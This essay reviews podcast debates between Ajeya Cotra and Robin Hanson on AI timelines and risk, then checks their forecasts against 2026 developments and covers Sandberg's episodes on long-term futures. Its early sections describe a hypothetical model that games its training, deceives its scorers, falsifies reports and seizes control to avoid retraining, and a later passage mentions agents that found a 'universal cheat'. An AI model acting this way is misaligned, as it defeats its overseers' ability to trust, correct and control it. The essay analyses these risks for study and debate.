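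The "naive" safety measures are fairly serious. Magma hires thoughtful people to do the scoring, penalizes any bad behavior it finds, and sets up situations that tempt Alex to misbehave. Cotra expected these measures to fix most everyday problems, such as abusive language or deleted files.

People can reward only what *looks* good to them, so if they are wrong about something and Alex knows better, the honest answer gets the lower score. Cotra's example was the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s, when a model that had worked out that the Earth goes around the sun would have scored better by hiding it. Alex would also know that it was in training and understand the people scoring it, much as a student may know how a professor's politics affect grades. Cotra calls the resulting strategy "playing the training game", in which Alex behaves well when that scores well and deceives people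 when deception scores better. Penalizing the lies that people catch doesn't remove the problem, because Alex is still rewarded for the lies they miss.

The damage is small until Magma puts Alex to work. Hundreds of thousands of copies of Alex, or more, then run the company's research and business faster than anyone can follow. People can no longer judge individual decisions, such as how many toothbrushes to stock in an Indiana warehouse, so they reward results such as quarterly profits. Alex can then falsify the reports, move money and take over the computers it runs on. Eventually it seizes control openly, because people could otherwise lower its rewards or retrain it. If Magma catches an early attempt and penalizes it, the training may teach Alex to wait until it can succeed.

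### Objections and countermeasures

Docker doubted that a model could carry out such a plan, since one absurd step out of 21 could ruin it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete all 21 steps only 34% of the time, compared with 81% for a model that gets each step right 99% of the time. Cotra replied that small gains in reliability therefore matter a lot, and that a model can generate many attempts and pick the best. She predicted that this objection would start to look outdated within about five years.

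It is harder to explain why training would produce a schemer at all. Early in training, Alex knows too little to deceive anyone, and trying to help people is a good way to score well. It might keep that habit, much as most people with ambitions don't steal to achieve them. Cotra replies in the essay that many other drives, such as curiosity or a drive to finish tasks quickly, would also raise the score early on. Once Alex understands its situation, honesty can at best score as well as playing the training game. She thought it risky to assume that training powerful enough to transform the world would miss a strategy that earns more reward.

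That reply shows that nobody should count on Alex to be honest, but not that a takeover is likely. Training may stop at behavior that scores well but falls short of the highest possible score. It also counts rewards only up to the end of each episode, a single run of a task, so it is not obvious why Alex would care about controlling its rewards forever. Cotra argued that almost any other long-term goal would also give Alex a reason to escape human control. Magma does train Alex to make long-range plans, but being able to plan is different from having long-term goals of its own.

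Docker suggested several remedies:

- Train Alex to value honesty above everything else. Cotra replied that people cannot reward an honest answer when they don't know which answer is true. If they train only on questions they are sure about, Alex may learn to answer as a person would, even when it knows more.
- Let Alex work out what people value by watching them, an approach associated with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Cotra thought this would probably work no better than asking people directly, because their mistakes also show in how they live.
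- Learn only from the wisest people. Cotra compared this to the medieval Church choosing its most thoughtful priests.
- Look inside the model to see how it reaches its answers, which researchers call interpretability. Cotra was most hopeful about this, although the methods of 2022 were weak. She was not worried that the work might be slow, since other models could learn to do it faster.

### Hanson's measures

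Hanson once believed forecasts of rapid AI progress. In 1984 he left the University of Chicago for Silicon Valley, partly because of excited news coverage of AI. In the Future of Life Institute's *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he describes a similar burst of excitement and worry roughly every 30 years, including in the 1930s and 1960s. If five such booms have already passed, he reasons, the chance that this one is different may be no more than about one in five, though he adds that even those odds could deserve attention.

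Hanson based his own forecast on where the world's income goes. Most of it still pays for human work, and the share that goes to computers and software has grown slowly. He suggested comparing how far machines have come in the last 20 years with how far they still have to go. If they have five times as far to go, the rest will take a century at the same pace. His past estimates came to several centuries. A breakthrough much larger or more general than past ones could shorten this, and so could emulated human brains, the subject of his book *The Age of Em*.

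Hanson looked for signs of such a change in three places:

- **Share prices.** If investors expected AI to transform the economy, technology companies should have become much more valuable compared with other companies. Hanson thought that this had happened more dramatically during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s than in the ten years before the interview.
- **Jobs.** He had studied about 900 kinds of job in the United States from 1999 to 2019. Automation did not speed up, and the features that made a job easy to automate did not change.
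- **Customers.** People were excited about GPT-3 and image generators, so the most direct test was whether anyone would pay for them.

The jobs study is the most careful of these, but its data end in 2019, before GPT-3 existed.

Hanson also thought it was too early for most safety work. He argued that nobody could have designed good brakes before knowing roughly how heavy and fast cars would be. He wanted examples of AI going wrong where a lot was at stake, such as in finance or policing, and was not impressed by Docker's example of a game character that ran in circles to satisfy a badly written goal. He said people who wanted to help could put money in a fund and spend it when the problems were clearer. He had held this view for some time. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said of work on AI risk that "probably now isn't the right time."

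Docker worried that the evidence might come too late, and argued that the small sums going into safety were a sensible hedge. Hanson was more concerned about other downsides, such as regulation, fear, and talented people turning away from other problems. A fund would partly address Docker's worry, but it couldn't provide years of experience at short notice.

### Where they disagree

Cotra and Hanson both extrapolated steady trends, and both expected machines to do most human work eventually. Cotra extrapolated the amount of computation used for AI, and thought that enough of it would probably produce a broadly capable system. Hanson extrapolated the income AI generates, and expected it to grow through thousands of improvements that mostly help one industry at a time. They disagreed mainly about whether AI could do enough AI research to break the slow economic trend. Cotra thought this was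 likely within decades, while Hanson saw it as the same kind of break that people had wrongly predicted before.

They also disagreed about warning signs. Hanson expected real failures to show engineers what to fix. In Cotra's scenario, Alex would pass every test Magma could devise until a takeover could succeed, so a lack of visible failures would not be reassuring.

### The forecasts in 2026

Hanson lost the bet that he considered the most direct test. He had bet the economist Alex Tabarrok that products based on GPT-3 and similar models would bring in less than $1 billion. He recalled the period as about ten years and said that forecasters were evenly split. The Metaculus question *Will Robin Hanson win a bet* gives the deadline as the start of 2025, and forecasters there ended up giving him a 0.1% chance.

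Cotra's 2020 forecast also underestimated AI, and its median of 2050 now looks about twenty years too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that she was roughly right about spending and hardware prices but badly underestimated algorithmic progress. Her estimate of that progress relied mainly on one paper about image recognition, and she had said it was the part she had researched least. Algorithms became about 3 times as efficient each year, compared with the 1.3 times she expected. With all the trends combined, effective computation for training grew 10.7 times a year instead of 3.6, or about 140,000 times over five years instead of 600. John Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's updated version of the model and got a date of 2030.

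| Forecast | Event | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's income trend | Machines earn as much as human workers | Several centuries away |
| Laplace's rule | Transformative AI | About 2091 |
| Grace's survey | Machines do every task better than workers | 2059 |
| Cotra in 2020 | Enough computation to train a brain-sized model | 2050 |
| Cotra in 2022 | Transformative AI | About 2040 |
| Crox's recalculation | Human-level AI | 2030 |

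AI did advance early in software engineering, as Cotra had expected. She now works at METR, which measures AI abilities by how long the same tasks take a human expert. In January 2026 the best model on METR's software tests succeeded about half the time on tasks that take an expert five hours, and Cotra predicted that this length would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks a newer model reached about 12 hours, although the plausible range was 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast "much too conservative." AI has also solved famous open problems in mathematics, a field where she had said models could generate unlimited practice material.

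The wider economy still looks more like Hanson's picture. Measured productivity gains from AI are small, and growth is far below 20% a year. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* covers fast-growing AI revenue and a mathematical breakthrough, but also AI's continuing difficulty running a business. However, Cotra's scenario would show up late in economic statistics, because she expected AI to speed up AI research first.

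That seems to be happening. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that by some point in 2027, assuming no major deliberate slowdown, a company would rather have AIs do its research alone than the best human researchers without AI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, sees strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating, which depends partly on whether AI can go on improving itself without more computing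 power.

The takeover scenario is harder to test. In 2022 Cotra knew of no good example of a model that deceived people because it understood its own training. METR and Redwood Research have since investigated an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Cotra reports that the agents had developed a "universal cheat." One would expect this from systems that learn to score well by any means available. It is far from an attempt to seize power, and the investigators found and studied it, much as Hanson had hoped.

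Forecasts of an AI takeover still differ enormously. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks a takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause, but notes that there are many skeptics. In *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*, an interview with the writer Richard Hanania, Hanson gave less than a 1% chance to the kind of sudden catastrophe that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, has warned of. Hanania writes in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that Hanson does expect artificial life to conquer the Earth eventually, and doubts that the planet's future rulers will be much like us.

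## ChatGPT and the long-term future

Cotra expected transformative AI within the lifetimes of most listeners. Her third episode, *Ajeya Cotra on Thinking Clearly in a Rapidly Changing World*, is about how to think and plan if she is right. She and Docker compared two pictures of the future. In the "default" picture, progress continues at about today's pace, and humanity may travel between the stars or copy minds onto computers, but not until the year 3000 or 5000. In the "accelerating" picture, progress keeps speeding up and the same advances arrive within decades.

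### Cotra on an accelerating world

The view that growth accelerates depends on a feedback loop. Better farming feeds more people, more people have more ideas, and some of those ideas raise output again, so the growth rate itself rises. Cotra gave the example of an economy that doubles in a year, then in six months, then in three. Those times add up to two years (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2), so the economy would double infinitely often within two years if physical limits such as the speed of light didn't prevent it. But a naive extrapolation of human history gives infinite growth by about 2050, and Cotra concluded that growth would probably become radically faster before then.

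Cotra acknowledged that most economists are skeptical, because growth has been roughly constant for a century and they distrust older data. She replied that standard models of innovation give constant growth only if someone picks the right settings, and that small changes produce either acceleration or stagnation. Her reply supports stagnation as much as acceleration. The loop from wealth to population to invention also weakened in the twentieth century, when richer families had fewer children. AI could restart it, because a richer economy could buy more computers to do the inventing, but the forecast would then depend on AI, and the long historical record would add little.

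Docker saw an amazing new AI paper almost every week and asked how to tell which picture was right. Cotra thought the weekly news was little help. She would look for several years of American economic growth at 3 or 3.5% instead of 2.5%, for scientists reporting that AI sped up their work, and for a company like Google doing its 2022 work with half the staff. She expected economists to notice surprisingly fast growth within about ten years. Four years later, the clearest of these signs is that AI research has sped up.

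Docker then asked Cotra to imagine meeting again in 2070 after nothing radical had happened. Her best guess was that AI had remained too unreliable for valuable independent work, or had needed more computation or data than anyone could supply, and that investment had then dried up. She gave this at least a 20% chance, "maybe more like 30%." Docker pointed out that someone extrapolating from the moon landing would have expected a moon colony by 2000. Cotra agreed that trends can mislead, but said they can also underestimate progress, and that following them had worked better than trusting intuitions about what sounds absurd.

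Some people she knew had stopped saving for retirement, but she thought even a 20% chance of reaching 70 in a normal world was a reason to save something. She also thought AI safety researchers should work on the systems that might arrive in the next ten years and, if those didn't arrive, on those that might arrive in the ten years after that. Nobody knows what AI will look like in 30 years, so a longer forecast would give researchers little else to work on. It would matter more to a donor, who could save money or spend it on building up the field.

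Cotra has continued to expect change to accelerate. In a later interview posted by Wilbin, she said there was a pretty good chance that the world of 2050 would be as different from today's as today's is from the world of hunter-gatherers.

### Why Hanson thinks aliens exist

In the same episode, Cotra criticized Hanson's *The Age of Em* for making precise claims without analysis, such as the claim that factories would copy themselves in a month. Hanson, the next guest, presented a theory with only three adjustable numbers.

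In *Robin Hanson on Grabby Aliens and When Humanity Will Meet Them*, Hanson divides civilizations into quiet and loud. A quiet civilization, like ours so far, does nothing visible from very far away. A loud or "grabby" one spreads through space and changes what it finds, perhaps by taking whole stars apart.

The theory starts from the puzzle of why humanity seems to have appeared so early. The universe is almost 14 billion years old, but the average star will last about 5 trillion years. Earth has existed for about 5 billion years and has about one billion habitable years left. If life can also arise around long-lived stars, nearly all the time available for it is still to come.

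Hanson's *hard steps* make the puzzle much worse. A hard step is a change so unlikely that most planets never complete it in the time they have; candidates include photosynthesis and multicellular life. The chance of completing one is roughly proportional to the time available, so the chance of completing six in a row grows with the sixth power of time. A planet with twice as long has 64 times the chance, and one with a thousand times as long has 10^18 times the chance. If the universe stayed empty until we appeared, almost every civilization should appear much later than ours did.

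Hanson argues that any civilization arising on an untouched planet must arise early. Loud civilizations are already spreading and will fill the universe within a few billion years, leaving no such planets. He therefore treats our early date as evidence that aliens exist, even though we have never seen any.

He fits the model's three numbers to three facts:

| Number in the model | Fact that sets it | Result |
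|---|---|---|
| How often loud civilizations appear | Today's date, treated as a typical date for a new civilization | About one per million galaxies |
| How many hard steps life must pass | The timing of life on Earth | About six, plausibly three to nine |
| How fast loud civilizations expand | An apparently empty sky | About half the speed of light |

Life appeared roughly 400 million years into Earth's history, and the planet has about a billion habitable years left. When a planet happens to complete several hard steps in time, the gaps between them tend to be similar in length, as does the time left over at the end. The two figures for Earth therefore suggest how many hard steps fit into its history, even if the steps themselves are unknown.

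The estimate of how fast loud civilizations expand comes from the fact that we don't see any. If they expanded slowly, their light would reach us long before they did, and a typical newcomer would see altered regions in the sky much larger than the full moon. If they expand at half the speed of light or more, newcomers get little warning. By the time a typical civilization appears, loud ones already occupy about half of space, but a planet that could see them would probably already be inside their territory. In *Once we can see them, it's too late*, Aaronson explains most of this reasoning without the mathematics and admits to being less interested in the details of the model.

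Docker asked whether we might be alone. Hanson said this could explain our early date only if long-lived stars cannot support life and there were very few hard steps. Reducing the steps is not enough, since even two would leave a factor of a million to explain. The stars matter more. Many small stars give off violent flares, and their planets can end up with one side always facing the star. Hanson thinks life in deep oceans could survive both, but this is a guess, since nobody has found life beyond Earth. If he is wrong about small stars, much of the evidence for the deadline disappears.

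The model also assumes that a loud civilization would be easy to notice. Hanson called this his own judgment, separate from the mathematics. If aliens leave the stars alone and use something else, they could be expanding more slowly and already be in view.

### Meeting them, or failing to

Hanson estimates that humanity will meet another loud civilization in roughly a billion years if it expands, and in about twice that time if it stays home. He thinks the data determine each of the three numbers only to within a factor of two to four, so the estimate is very rough. He expects that by the time they meet, both civilizations will have discovered all basic physical technology and will mainly be curious about how the other is organized.

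The larger question is whether we will get that far. Hanson is also known for the *great filter*, the name for whatever stops dead matter from turning into a civilization that spreads through space. The hard steps are the part of the filter that humanity has already passed. The part still ahead depends on how many quiet civilizations there are for each loud one. If there are a million, there may be about one in every galaxy, and our own chance of becoming loud is one in a million. Even with only ten, the chance is 10%. Finding the ruins of many quiet civilizations would therefore be terrible news. According to the EA Forum, Hanson was writing a book in April 2022 with the working title *Grabby Aliens: Will We Pass the Great Filter?*

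Hanson guessed that we will stay quiet and then die out, although he would prefer otherwise. He expected a stronger world government, because people like deciding things together and fear what their descendants might become. Such a government could enforce its rules within the solar system but not across thousands of stars, so it would have a reason to stop anyone from leaving. It would also "rot," as large software systems do when years of changes leave every part dependent on the others. He gave nuclear power as an example of what regulators can already block.

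Docker objected that spaceships would get cheaper, and that a single successful colony would be enough. Hanson replied that surveillance would improve as well. His reply is plausible over a few centuries, but over a billion years, a government that he expects to decay would have to stop every launch. His forecast makes more sense if the civilization dies out fairly soon than if it has to keep preventing launches for that long.

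His account of history also shows how quickly things could change before any such government exists. By his figures, animal brains doubled about every 30 million years, early humans every 250,000 years, farming societies every 1,000 years, and the industrial economy every 15 years. Each new way of life grew between 60 and 250 times as fast as the one before. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months, faster than anything in Cotra's definition of transformative AI.

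### ChatGPT reaches the podcast

OpenAI's engineers had not expected ChatGPT to be very popular, but by January 2023 it had an estimated 100 million users. The Future of Life Institute's first episode about it, *Anders Sandberg on ChatGPT and the Future of AI* (2022), came out fifteen days after the chatbot.

The institute has published only lists of topics for Sandberg's three episodes, as with Boulanin's. In the 15 December episode, he and Docker spent almost ten minutes on whether AI would keep surprising people, longer than on any other topic. They spent about eight minutes on how language models fail, another eight or so on AI safety, and nearly as long on whether the models could write college essays.

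About three minutes of the discussion dealt with models trained on their own output. The worry is that each model slightly underrepresents rare words and unusual facts, so a series of models that learn only from each other gradually loses them. Later experiments found this loss, but also found that it is much smaller if developers keep the original human text in the training data. Cotra's examples of chess and theorem proving avoid most of the problem because a program can check each result and throw out the bad ones.

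Another topic was whether language models understand anything. One can still deny that they do, especially if understanding requires consciousness. But the stronger claim, that they only recombine what people have written, is much harder to defend now that AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics.

The episode ended with the idea that AIs should be uncertain about values. The best-known argument for this comes from Stuart Russell's research group. Suppose an AI thinks its plan has a 70% chance of doing people 10 units of good and a 30% chance of doing them 20 units of harm. If it goes ahead on its own, the average result is 7 − 6 = 1. If it first lets a person who knows whether the plan is harmful stop it, the average is 7. The AI therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch. That reason weakens as the AI becomes more certain, or if it thinks the person often makes mistakes.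 This approach also would not help with a system like Cotra's Alex, which knows what people want but cares about something else.

Sandberg returned to the podcast in July 2025 for *What Happens After Superintelligence?*, which ends with how hard it is to design reliable AI systems. The question of how models fail was therefore still being discussed after the first version of ChatGPT.

### Physics and the value of the future

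Sandberg's other two episodes are on similar topics to *Grand Futures*, a book he was writing. He told 80,000 Hours that the book is mostly about what physics would allow a mature civilization to do, and that he doesn't discuss what "good" and "grand" mean until relatively late. The episodes followed the same order, with physics on 22 December and values a week later.

The Future of Life Institute's *Anders Sandberg on Grand Futures and the Limits of Physics* (2022) spends about ten minutes on how rich humanity could become and another ten on whether a grand future requires space travel. Waste heat connects the two questions, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, while Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use grew 2.5% a year, it would match the sunlight in about 350 years. At 25% a year, it would take about 40.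 The planet would be too hot to live on long before then. People can get richer without using more energy, so waste heat does not firmly limit wealth, but heavy industry would eventually have to leave Earth or stop growing.

A large universe could also make moral disagreements easier to settle. Suppose one group wants as many happy people as possible and another wants to keep Earth wild. They conflict on Earth, but if the first group settles distant galaxies and the second keeps the planet, both get most of what they want. This is a simple example of trade between moral theories, another of the episode's topics. Such trade works badly when one side cares about what happens everywhere, for example if it thinks the other's colonies will be full of suffering. Hanson's point about distance is also a problem, because nobody could make the colonists keep their promises once they had left.

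At over fourteen minutes, the longest topic in the Future of Life Institute's *Anders Sandberg on the Value of the Future* (2022) is how to respond when our values change. People in the past accepted slavery, so fixing today's values permanently would probably preserve some terrible mistakes. But letting them change very quickly could destroy something important before anyone noticed. Hanson's world government would risk too little change, and his star colonies too much.

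The episode also asks whether the universe could contain infinite value, which would be a serious problem for anyone who wants to do as much good as possible. The argument goes as follows:

1. The universe may be infinite, and if so it probably contains infinitely many good lives.
2. If each good life adds at least some fixed amount of value, the total is infinite.
3. Anything a person does changes only a finite part of the universe.
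4. Adding a finite amount to an infinite total leaves it the same size.
5. So saving a million lives does not make the universe any better.

Almost everyone rejects the conclusion, but it is hard to say which step is wrong. A natural objection is that nobody needs the total. If two possible universes differ only in whether a million people live or die, we can compare them on that difference and ignore the rest. The effects of our actions also can't travel faster than light, which limits how much we have to compare. Hanson estimated that humanity's choice between quiet and loud would affect about a million galaxies for a billion years, which is enormous but finite.

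The objection is convincing for ordinary decisions, and comparing the differences between two universes seems good enough for deciding whether to prevent a nuclear war. But the comparison requires some way of matching the people or places in one universe with those in the other. It gives no answer when the universes differ in infinitely many places, and it fails if our actions could have infinitely many effects over endless time.

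### The guests of early 2023

The podcast moved clearly toward AI in early 2023, judging by the Future of Life Institute's episode titles and summaries. Of the 17 episodes released between January and April, 11 were mainly about AI and none was about nuclear weapons. The AI episodes made up about two-thirds of the running time, up from 46% in the previous three months.

Connor Leahy, of the AI safety company Conjecture, appeared five times, for almost six hours in total. Neel Nanda spent two episodes on how researchers can work out what happens inside a neural network, the approach that had given Cotra the most hope. Lennart Heim spent two on the computing power behind AI and how governments might monitor or restrict it. Emilia Javorsky stood in as host for two interviews with Sean Ekins, who had reversed an AI system for discovering drugs and found that it produced the nerve agent VX.

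The podcast still covered the long-term future. Tobias Baumann talked about space colonization and the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, and Leahy and Nanda both answered questions about aliens. The poker player Liv Boeree discussed how competition pushes people into choices that leave everyone worse off, and the venture capitalist Maryanna Saenko talked about investment and philanthropy.

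In an episode released on 26 January 2023, Leahy and Docker discussed whether anyone could slow AI down. In March the institute published its open letter calling for a pause in AI training. The institute does not appear to have said why it chose these guests, or whether ChatGPT or plans for the letter influenced the choice.
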